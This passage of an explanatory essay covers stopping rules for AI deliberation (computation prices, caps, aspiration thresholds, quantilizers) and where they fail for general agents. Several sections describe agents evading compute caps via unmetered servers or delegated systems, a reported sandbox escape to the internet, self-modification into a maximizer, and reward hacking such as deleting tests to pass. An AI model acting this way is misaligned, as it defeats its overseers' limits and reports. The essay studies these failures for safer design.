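where *s*′ is the list of results after the best next computation. When *b* is 0, the program can only stop and take the option with the highest expected utility.

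The remaining budget can affect which computation is best, as well as when to stop. In the earlier problem, option A is worth 10, and option B is worth 14 if it passes two tests, each with an even chance, and 2 otherwise. Suppose there is also an option C, which is worth 4 or 12 with equal chance, and a single test shows which. If the tests are free, the best way to begin depends on how many the program can run:

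| Tests allowed | Best first step | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Take A | 10 |
| 1 | Test C | 11 |
| 2 | Run B's first test | 11.5 |
| 3 | Test either B or C | 11.75 |

If the program has only one test, it shouldn't use it on B, because a single pass wouldn't make B better than A. If it has two, it should start with B. If B passes, the second test gives an expected value of 12. If B fails, the program can still use the second test on C, for an expected value of 11.

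In this example, the program has to know its limit to choose well. Suppose the designer will stop it after either one or two tests, with equal chance, and doesn't tell it which. If it starts with B, its expected value is 10 when it is stopped after one test, because it then takes A, and 11.5 when it is stopped after two, for an average of 10.75. Starting with C gives 11 in either case, so that is the best plan. A program that knew its limit each time would average 11.25.

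Russell and Subramanian's results for deadlines follow the same pattern. The best program runs a single procedure when the deadline is known, but may start with a quicker one when it isn't. A designer who keeps the deadline secret, perhaps so that the program can be interrupted at any time, therefore gives up some quality to have an early answer.

### Simon's aspiration level

Simon's *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* illustrates a quality threshold with the example of someone selling a house. The seller regards $15,000 as acceptable and takes the first offer that reaches this aspiration level. A rational seller would still prefer $25,000 to $16,000, but Simon pointed out that the seller may have to accept or refuse one offer before seeing the next. A threshold can also make a search much shorter. Simon estimated that sixteen moves from the middle of a chess game could be played in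 about 10^24 ways. By looking for a clearly winning line instead of the best one, he had to examine fewer than 100 lines in each of two positions.

In an appendix, he showed how to set the level optimally. The seller should accept an offer if it is at least as high as the price they could expect by waiting. Suppose one offer arrives on each of four days, equally likely to be anywhere between $10,000 and $20,000, and the seller has to accept the last one. We can work backwards from the last day, when the expected offer is $15,000:

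| Day | Lowest acceptable offer |
|---|---|
| 1 | $16,953 |
| 2 | $16,250 |
| 3 | $15,000 |
| 4 | Any |

The expected sale price is $17,417. If the seller instead accepted any offer of at least $15,000 on each of the first three days, it would be $17,188, only about 1% less.

To calculate these levels, the seller needs to know the probability of every offer on every later day. Simon thought real sellers rarely know this. He suggested that they start with a high price, watch the offers and adjust. Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022), in *Satisficing*, review evidence that used-car dealers also start high, then lower the price at fixed intervals until the car sells.

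Artinger and colleagues also point out that the best solution to a search problem is often a threshold. Suppose a program generates random plans whose values are equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to *S*, and keeps the best one. If the price of each plan is *c*, the program should stop once it has a plan worth at least *S* − √(2*cS*). When *c* is 0.02 and *S* is 1, the threshold is 80% of the maximum, and the program examines five plans on average. If the stakes rise and *S* is 100, the threshold rises to 98% and the average to 50 plans. An optimal threshold is therefore another way of applying a price, and deliberation still grows with the stakes. If the designer instead fixes the threshold at 80% of the maximum, the program examines five plans on average whatever the stakes.

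A program can also satisfice when it has to learn how good its options are. *Guaranteed satisficing and finite regret* (2018) analyzes a rule that scores each action by

*n* × (average reward − aspiration level),

where *n* is the number of times the program has tried the action, and chooses the action with the highest score. With an aspiration level of 0.5, an action that has averaged 0.6 over 100 trials scores 10, and one that has averaged 0.4 over 20 trials scores −2. More trials tend to raise the score of a satisfactory action and lower the score of an unsatisfactory one. The paper proves that, if some action's true reward rate is above the level, the rule eventually settles on satisfactory actions. If every rate is below the level, however, all the scores keep falling, so the program keeps switching between actions and never settles.

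Russell and Subramanian's universal program also stops at an aspiration level when its answers lose value at a known rate. To calculate this level, the program needs the designer to specify how delay affects utility.

### Does a threshold make a search mild?

A threshold sets a minimum quality, but it doesn't stop a program from searching much harder than it needs to. The article *soft optimizer* illustrates this with a machine that has to paint one car pink. Suppose the machine's utility is 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise. A second pink car adds no utility in itself, but a 99.99% chance of success still has a higher expected utility than a 99.9% chance. The machine could therefore go to extreme lengths to make success slightly more certain, even painting more cars in case something is wrong with the first.

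The designer could instead tell the machine to accept any plan with at least a 95% chance of success. A modest plan is then good enough, but an extreme plan with a 99.999999% chance also passes, and the threshold gives the machine no reason to prefer the modest one.

Whether this matters depends on how the program uses the threshold. Simon's seller considers offers one at a time and accepts the first that is good enough. A machine that considers simple plans first and follows the same rule would buy a tin of paint and stop looking. The danger is greater if the machine considers plans in another order, or if part of its search already looks for the best plan. As *soft optimizer* points out, taking the highest-ranked option can be just as easy for a program as picking one of the good ones at random.

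Satisficing has a further problem if the agent can change itself. *Satisficers want to become maximisers* argues that if such an agent has a plan that meets its threshold, it could also meet the threshold by turning itself into a maximizer and letting the maximizer carry out the plan. A maximizer's expected utility is at least as high, and becoming one may be easier than following a complicated plan directly.

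This shows that the change is acceptable to the agent, not that the agent has any reason to prefer it. But a commenter gave an example in which the agent must change to meet its threshold. Sally wants an expected prize of at least 9 paperclips. In a game show, she gets 8 if she loses a coin toss. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and if she refuses, she gets 10. As a satisficer, she would accept the 9, so her expected prize before the toss is 8.5, which is too low. If she becomes a maximizer first, she will refuse the 9, and her expected prize is exactly 9. Another commenter replied that she doesn't need to change if she chooses a whole strategy at the start instead of one move at a time. She can then plan to refuse the 9, and can still use a different rule to choose between strategies that meet the threshold.

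Other replies change what counts as satisfactory. One commenter proposed capping the value of each outcome before averaging. An agent that wants an average of at least 9 paperclips would accept a 1 in 10^100 chance of 10^101 paperclips, because the average is 10. If each outcome is capped at 9 paperclips, this gamble is worth almost nothing. Another proposed a target with an upper bound, so that producing too many paperclips counts as a failure. Both changes rule out some extreme plans, but an agent that maximizes the revised utility would still try to make success as certain as possible.

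*Quantilizers* limit the strength of the selection. A quantilizer starts with a distribution of ordinary actions, ranks them by expected utility, and chooses at random from, say, the top 1%. This makes any action at most 100 times as likely as before. If a dangerous plan has a one in a million chance in the original distribution, the quantilizer chooses it with a probability of at most one in 10,000. Unlike a simple satisficer, a quantilizer isn't indifferent between staying as it is and becoming a maximizer. But *soft optimizer* notes that it may fall short when good long-term outcomes are very unlikely under ordinary behaviour.

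In *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024), Dima, Fischer and colleagues use a target that can have both upper and lower bounds. The designer specifies a set of acceptable results, such as buying exactly 10 apples and oranges in total for at most €1 each. The agent must keep its expected totals within this set. At each decision, it calculates what every action could lead to and mixes actions so that the target remains achievable. It can use the remaining freedom to favour safer actions.

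Suppose the expected total has to be 5, the safest action leads to 4, and another leads to 8. The agent takes the safest action with probability 75%, the highest that still meets the target, because 0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × 8 = 5. No single run produces 5, so a target for the average may not suit a task that has to succeed every time. The method also needs a complete model of a finite environment in which no state recurs. Dima and colleagues guarantee that the agent meets its target, but they describe their safety criteria as heuristic.

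Their algorithm finishes in a fixed number of computational steps, so its designer can also predict how much it will compute. A quantilizer, or a program with a revised utility function, could still spend any amount of time estimating the consequences of its actions. A designer who wants to restrict the amount of computation as well as the kind of plan would need a separate limit.

### Combining the three

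The next table compares the three rules and their combinations, using the model from the start of this section. The price is 0.01 per unit, the limit is 10 units, and the threshold is 95% of a perfect answer's value. A combined rule stops the program as soon as any of its parts would. On the slow task, the answer improves at a tenth of the usual rate, and on the last task, its value never exceeds 90% of a perfect answer's. We assume that the program can judge the quality of its answer and how fast it is improving. Each entry gives the stopping time, followed by the share of a perfect answer's value that the program gives up.

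| Rule | Ordinary task, stakes 1 | Ordinary task, stakes 1,000 | Slow task, stakes 1,000 | Task with a 90% ceiling, stakes 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 4.6 (1%) | 11.5 (under 0.01%) | 92.1 (0.01%) | 4.5 (11%) |
| Limit | 10 (under 0.01%) | 10 (under 0.01%) | 10 (37%) | 10 (10%) |
| Threshold | 3.0 (5%) | 3.0 (5%) | 30.0 (5%) | Never stops |
| Price and limit | 4.6 (1%) | 10 (under 0.01%) | 10 (37%) | 4.5 (11%) |
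| Threshold and limit | 3.0 (5%) | 3.0 (5%) | 10 (37%) | 10 (10%) |
| Threshold and price | 3.0 (5%) | 3.0 (5%) | 30.0 (5%) | 4.5 (11%) |
| All three | 3.0 (5%) | 3.0 (5%) | 10 (37%) | 4.5 (11%) |

On the ordinary task, every rule loses at most 5% of the value, so the choice of rule hardly matters. It matters more on the slow task. Under a price, the program loses almost none of the value, but it computes for eight times as long as on the ordinary task with the same stakes. Under a limit, it stops on time but loses 37% of the value, which is 368 when the stakes are 1,000. No rule can both stay within the limit and reach 95% of the value on the slow task, because reaching 95% takes 30 units and the limit allows only 10.

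An observer who doesn't know the task can state a maximum time only if the rule includes a limit. Adding a threshold saves computation on easy tasks. It also helps identify tasks that were too hard, because on those the program reaches its limit with an answer below the threshold. The designer can then decide whether to accept the answer or allow more time. Adding a price helps when progress levels off early. On the task with a 90% ceiling, a program with only a threshold and a limit uses all 10 units. With a price as well, it stops at 4.5 units, and its answer is only one percentage point worse.

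The rules also depend on different information. To apply a limit, the program only has to count its computations. To apply a threshold, it has to estimate the quality of its current answer, and it will stop too early if that estimate is too high. To apply a price, it has to predict how much the answer will improve with more computation, and it will stop too late if it predicts too much improvement.

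Simon also suggested lowering the aspiration level when satisfactory answers are hard to find. Suppose the program checks its answer after every unit of computing, and the threshold stays at 95% for three units and then falls by five percentage points per unit. The program still stops after 3 units on the ordinary task. It stops after 5 on the task with a 90% ceiling, and after 10 on the slow task, with an answer worth 63%. The threshold reaches zero after 22 units, so the program always stops by then, even if the designer sets no separate limit.

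Simon also described agents that respond to failure by keeping their level instead of lowering it and looking for new alternatives, and he thought that more persistent agents would rely more on this. A program that does so computes more when a task is hard, and may never stop if no satisfactory answer exists. So a designer who uses a threshold to restrict deliberation must also specify what the program does when its search fails.

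## What the theory assumes and general agents may not satisfy

A penalty on computation, a limit or a threshold restricts deliberation as intended only if the agent fits the model behind it. The mail sorter fits well because it runs on one chip, handles one kind of problem and only chooses a bin for each letter. An agent that writes software, buys services or starts other programs fits less well.

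### A machine that stays the same

Russell and Subramanian define the machine as a "fixed interpreter" for the agent's program. The agent's actions can change its environment, but not the machine. Callaway and colleagues similarly assume that computations "have no external effects", so a computation can only change the agent's beliefs and use up resources.

A general agent may be able to rent a server, start copies of itself or send part of a problem to another model. Getting more computing power can then be part of the best plan, even if nobody gave the agent that goal. In the earlier example of three procedures, the second takes 5 seconds and has a quality of 0.5, and the third takes 7 seconds and has a quality of 0.7. With a known deadline of 6 seconds, the best program runs the second procedure and gets 0.5. But if the agent can spend 2 seconds obtaining a machine twice as fast, the third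 procedure takes only 3.5 seconds, so the agent finishes after 5.5 seconds and gets 0.7. The best program therefore obtains the faster machine, even though the designer's utility function assigns no value to having one.

A cap can create the same incentive as a deadline. In the earlier comparison of stopping rules, a cap of 10 units left the program with an answer worth 632 on the slow task with stakes of 1,000. Ten more units would raise this to 865, so getting around the cap would be worth 233. On the ordinary task with stakes of 1, getting around it would be worth less than 0.0001. The incentive is strongest on hard tasks with high stakes, where a designer may most want the cap to hold. A threshold removes the incentive once the answer is good enough, but not when the program can't reach the threshold with the computing it has.

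Penalizing an agent for thinking gives it a reason to move its thinking somewhere the penalty doesn't apply. *Exploring Mild Behaviour in Embedded Agents*, a forum post, suggests that the penalty might partly prevent this. While the penalty is high, the agent takes the first good-enough plan it finds, and most such plans don't evade the penalty. Suppose one plan in five is good enough, and one in 1,000 is good enough and also moves the agent's thinking to an unmetered server. An agent that takes the first good-enough plan has a 0.5% chance of choosing one that evades the penalty. If there were no penalty and the agent compared 5,000 plans, it would have a 99.3% chance of finding at least one good-enough plan that moves its thinking to the unmetered server.

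But the agent makes many decisions and needs to evade the penalty for computation only once. If the chance of evasion is 0.5% per decision, the chance that it has happened at least once is 39% after 100 decisions and 92% after 500. *Exploring Mild Behaviour in Embedded Agents* also warns that the agent's behaviour could change suddenly, because partial evasion reduces the penalty, so the agent searches harder and is more likely to find further ways to evade it.

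Doan reported in *Another OpenAI sandbox fails, agentic AI system gains internet access* (September 2026) that an agent in training had got around a block on internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot, including one as simple as what the capital of France is.

A designer can respond by enforcing the cap from outside the program, for instance by having the operating system stop the process when its budget runs out. The budget should include work by other programs that the agent starts or calls. Arbital's *Mild optimization*, an encyclopedia article on AI systems that don't search too hard, points out that a capable system might build a second system to do the hard searching because this takes less effort than doing the work itself. It is difficult to decide which outside work to count. A designer wants to count a calculation the agent delegates to a server, but not all the thinking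 people do after reading its report. Blocking outside services is simpler, but it also removes useful tools.

### Familiar tasks and answers the agent can grade

Russell and Subramanian's construction methods require the designer to know the quality and running time of every procedure, and the distribution of deadlines. Their learning theorem lets the designer estimate the qualities from sample episodes instead, but this can take many samples. By the standard formula, estimating one procedure's quality to within 0.01 with 99% confidence takes about 26,500 episodes. The samples must also come from the same distribution as the agent's later tasks, and collecting more doesn't help if the tasks change.

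Suppose the agent meets a new kind of task on which the third procedure's quality falls from 0.7 to 0.2, while the second's stays at 0.5. With a deadline of 10 seconds, the program runs only the third procedure and returns an answer of quality 0.2. Even if a longer deadline gave the program time to run both, it would still return the third procedure's answer, because it compares the qualities the designer stored, not the answers themselves.

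An agent that judges its own answers can make a similar mistake. Callaway and colleagues reward the agent for the utility it expects when it stops, and note that this equals the true reward on average if the agent's model is unbiased. Suppose an agent believes its first answer is 95% likely to be right, but the true figure is 60%. Further reasoning would raise the true figure to 80%, and the computation required would offset 10 percentage points of that gain. The agent should keep reasoning, but it stops because it believes it can gain at most 5 points. An underconfident agent reasons for too long.

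If a designer trains a stopping policy by rewarding it for the utility the agent believes it has achieved, the policy could score well by choosing computations that make the agent more confident without improving its answers. Rewarding the policy for independently checked results would avoid this, but such results may be scarce for the open-ended tasks general agents are supposed to handle.

The agent's success can also change its tasks. If a program answers routine customer questions well, people may start bringing it difficult ones, and its old performance profile will no longer apply. Russell and Subramanian called the requirement of an unchanging distribution too restrictive.

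A designer can measure performance on tasks chosen to be unfamiliar to the agent and plan for the worst profile found instead of the average. Some work can also be checked separately, for example by running a program against tests that the agent didn't write. If the profile is wrong, a limit on computation still holds, but the designer no longer knows how good an answer to expect within it.

### Computation that took place during design

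Bounded optimality scores a program only on how it performs while running, so the work of designing or training it doesn't count. A program that computes very little while running may still depend on a great deal of earlier computation.

To build a chess endgame table, for example, a computer works backwards from every possible checkmate with a few pieces on the board and stores the result of every position. A program with the table can then play those endings perfectly by looking up the positions its moves lead to. A limit of a few lookups per move would hardly restrict the program, although finding the same moves without the table could take an enormous search.

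Training a neural network can also replace later search with stored responses. *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, another forum post, argues that training a network with a fixed amount of computing per run is unlikely to produce one that searches internally, since search uses a lot of computing and memory. It adds that we don't really know what kinds of program training selects for in realistic environments. If the argument is right, a tight limit on run-time computing makes an agent less likely to compare many plans, but training may still have selected strongly for its behaviour. If a training process keeps whichever of a million policies scores best on a flawed measure, that policy may exploit the flaw without considering any alternative at run time.

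A run-time cap still limits how much the agent can search, and the agent may have to search to handle a new situation well. The endgame table doesn't help in the middle of a game, and a trained habit may fail in a situation unlike those in training.

Memory can also let an agent get around a cap on computation per decision. Russell and Subramanian's machine returns to its initial state after every action, so nothing it computed for one letter carries over to the next. The kind of agent Abel and colleagues describe can keep memories from one decision to the next. If it may use 10 units of computation on each of 1,000 decisions, it could put up to 10,000 units into one long plan. To prevent this, a designer can clear the agent's memories between tasks, which also removes anything useful in them, or cap its total computation across all tasks. Neither measure removes the results of training,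 so the designer also has to examine what the training rewarded.

### An objective that may be wrong

A bounded-optimal program gets the highest expected score on the designer's utility function, whether or not that function describes what the designer really wants.

If the objective doesn't capture what the designer wants, a weaker search may be safer. Arbital argues that powerful optimization puts stress on every flaw in a system, and that milder optimization might relieve some of that stress. This applies to safety measures too. If a designer adds a penalty for side effects but defines it slightly wrongly, a program that tries to reduce the penalty as far as possible is more likely to find the mistake than one that accepts a fairly low penalty.

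How much a weaker search helps depends on where the errors are. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020) proves that if a utility function is never wrong by more than ε, even a perfect maximizer loses at most

2ε/(1 − γ),

where γ is the weight on each step relative to the one before. If utilities lie between 0 and 1, ε is 0.01 and γ is 0.9, the agent loses at most 0.2 out of a possible total of 10. There is little reason to weaken the search if the errors are this small everywhere.

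An objective can also be right about almost everything and badly wrong in a few places. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) proves that an objective can be catastrophic however slightly it is misspecified. The proof constructs one that is wrong only in a tiny region around the worst possible outcome. This doesn't show that such an objective is likely. The paper calls the construction "not particularly natural" and says the most natural objectives will probably be well aligned if they have to meet a strong enough condition.

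An example shows how a cap can help with such an objective. A program generates plans at random and picks the one with the highest score. Ordinary plans are equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 1, and their scores equal their true values. One plan in 10,000 exploits a flaw in the objective, so it gets the highest possible score, but its true value is −10.

| Plans compared | Chance of choosing the exploit | Average true value |
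|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.90 |
| 30 | 0.3% | 0.93 |
| 100 | 1% | 0.88 |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | −0.05 |
| 10,000 | 63% | −5.95 |

The program does best when it compares about 30 plans. With fewer, it misses good ordinary plans, and with more, the risk of choosing the exploit outweighs the small remaining improvements.

The same rise and fall can occur when a language model writes several answers to a question and a scoring model picks the one it rates highest. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the peak the *hacking threshold* and proves that, under certain conditions, selecting more strongly than this lowers the true quality of the chosen answer. To find the peak, a designer needs some measure of true quality besides the flawed score.

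Another remedy, besides a cap, is to penalize unusual answers. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) trains a second network to predict the scoring model's internal features on typical answers, then lowers the scores of answers whose features it predicts poorly. In its experiments, selection without this penalty eventually got worse as the number of answers grew, while selection with it kept improving. A designer who can recognize suspicious answers may therefore be able to allow more search.

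Some flaws in an objective do damage gradually. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) studies objectives that leave out some of what people care about, and shows that if optimization converges, it drives the missing attributes to their minimum. Suppose a clinic's scheduling program divides 10 staff hours between seeing patients quickly and checking their records for errors. The true value is the sum of the square roots of the hours spent on each, but the program's objective counts only speed. If it starts with two hours for speed and eight for checks, the true value is 4.24. As the program moves hours to speed, the true value rises to 4.47 at an equal split, then falls to 3.16 when no hours are left for checks. Stopping early might do some good, but only if the program stopped near the right point.

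Tests with a small budget may not reveal what happens with a larger one. *Goodhart's law* is the observation that a measure tends to become less reliable once people or programs aim for it. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes four forms of this problem, which roughly tend to appear in this order as optimization gets stronger:

- *Regressional*: the option with the highest score partly owes its place to a lucky error.
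- *Causal*: raising the measure doesn't raise the goal, because the two were only correlated.
- *Extremal*: the measure and the goal come apart at extreme values that nobody has seen before.
- *Adversarial*: other agents manipulate the measure.

The adversarial form is especially hard to detect early, because an adversary has reason to wait until testing is over.

### When a crude exploit comes first

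The case for weaker search assumes that exploits are harder to find than good solutions, which may not be true. Arbital acknowledges that even a limited search could find a "weak" solution with enormous consequences.

Suppose one plan in 20 is a crude exploit with a score of 0.9, and the other plans are as before. A program that tries one plan chooses the exploit 5% of the time. A cap of 10 plans would be close to the worst choice, because the exploit beats most ordinary plans and the chance of choosing it rises to 16%. The chance falls to 4% with 30 plans and to about 0.005% with 100, when the program has almost certainly found a good plan with a higher score.

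More search doesn't help if the exploit scores as well as a real solution. If an agent has to make a program pass its tests, deleting the tests may be quicker than repairing the program, and both get the full score. An agent that stops at a threshold score would accept the deletion as soon as it thought of it. A penalty on computation would favour the deletion, because it takes less work. The designer would have to fix the objective, for instance by running tests that the agent can't change.

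The quantilizers described earlier show when a restricted search does offer protection. According to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Jessica Taylor proved that choosing at random from the top 1% of a distribution of actions causes at most 100 times the expected harm of choosing from the whole distribution. Our program that compares random plans has a similar guarantee, because taking the best of *N* plans makes any plan at most *N* times as likely to be chosen as it would be in a single random draw. In the example with the rare exploit, the expected harm is 0.001 for a random plan, so it is at most 0.1 for the best of 100 plans.

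This guarantee holds only if the plans come from a reasonably safe distribution. If one plan in 20 is harmful, even a small multiple of that risk is too high. The guarantee also fails if the program uses the flawed objective to generate its plans, because it might then reach the exploit within a few steps. Limiting computation therefore gives weaker protection than limiting how far the program can depart from ordinary plans.

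MIRI also reports that quantilizers do badly in repeated games. One difficulty is that increases in probability can multiply across decisions. If each of three decisions can make a harmful action 100 times as likely, a sequence of three harmful actions can become a million times as likely. A designer could instead apply the rule once to a complete plan, but would then need a trustworthy distribution of complete plans. A reply to a comment on the newsletter of the research group Forethought calls the question of how to train a quantilizer an open problem.

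Russell later proposed a different response, which is to make the machine uncertain about its objective so that it has a reason to consult people. Suppose the machine thinks a plan has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to its user and a 40% chance of being worth −10. If it acts at once, the expected value is 2. If the user knows whether the plan is good and can veto it, the expected value is 6. Asking is therefore worth up to 4, calculated in the same way as the value of a computation. Asking is worth nothing if the user judges correctly only 60% of the time, or if the machine is already certain that the plan is good. The proposal therefore depends on the machine being uncertain about the plans it could be wrong about.

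Bengio, in *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, suggests a related approach to safety rules written in ordinary language, in which the system would assign probabilities to several precise interpretations of an ambiguous rule. For example, "don't disturb the patients" might forbid a robot from entering a ward at night, or only from waking anyone. If the first interpretation has a probability of 30%, a plan to enter at night without waking anyone has a 30% chance of breaking the rule. Checking several interpretations takes more computation. A program limited to 100 evaluations can check only 20 plans against five interpretations each, so a tight limit could prevent the checks that make the objective safer.

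### Thinking separately from acting

In Russell and Subramanian's model, a procedure recommends an action but doesn't carry it out, so the machine can discard an unfinished procedure when the deadline arrives. Discarding it does no harm in itself, but an agent that stops halfway through an action can cause harm.

Suppose an agent is moving customer records to a new database. If it moves them one at a time and deletes each original, an interruption leaves the records split between two places. If it copies everything, checks the copy and only then switches over, an interruption before the switch leaves the old database complete and in use. Engineers often group such changes into a *transaction*, which takes effect completely or not at all. This doesn't work for every action. An agent can't take back an email that someone has read, and it may not be able to recover a payment.

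Many agents also act while they think. An agent that searches the web or runs code to answer a question may reveal private information or change a file before it has settled on a plan. *Exploring Mild Behaviour in Embedded Agents* suggests that it would be hard to penalize the computing used to make a decision without also penalizing the computing used to carry it out. The penalty would then affect which plan the agent prefers, as well as how long it searches. If a careful transfer takes 50 units of computing and a risky one takes 5, a penalty of 0.1 per unit gives the risky transfer an advantage of 4.5 before the agent considers anything else. The post also notes that an agent might switch itself off when further computing would only lower its score, which is convenient after it has solved a set of puzzles but dangerous if it is monitoring a patient.

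The mail sorter avoids these problems with a "reject" option that takes no time to compute. Russell and Subramanian assign a value of 1 to a correct delivery, 0 to a wrong one, and at least 0 to a rejection. The machine starts with rejection as its answer and replaces it when a network finishes with a better one, so it always has something acceptable to do with the current letter when the next one arrives. If a rejection is worth 0.7, a one-second network that reads 59% of codes correctly isn't worth using, but a two-second network that reads 83% correctly is.

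Rejecting a letter is a safe default because the machine can do it at once, a person can still sort the letter, and the next letter is unaffected. For a general agent, the safe default may change as it works. A robot can safely stand still while waiting in a corridor, but it can't safely let go of a table it is helping someone carry. A self-driving car on a motorway may need 8 seconds to reach the hard shoulder before it can stop safely. If it has 60 seconds of computing time in all, it must start pulling over after 52 seconds at the latest, and its steering software must keep running until it has stopped.

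A designer can therefore give planning and acting separate budgets, and during planning limit the agent to tools that change nothing. Before each action, the agent should have enough time left to finish it, undo it or reach a safe stopping point. If it doesn't, it should take its default instead of starting the action. Someone also has to handle the work the default leaves. For example, if six letters arrive each minute, a sorter that rejects them all sends 360 an hour to people.
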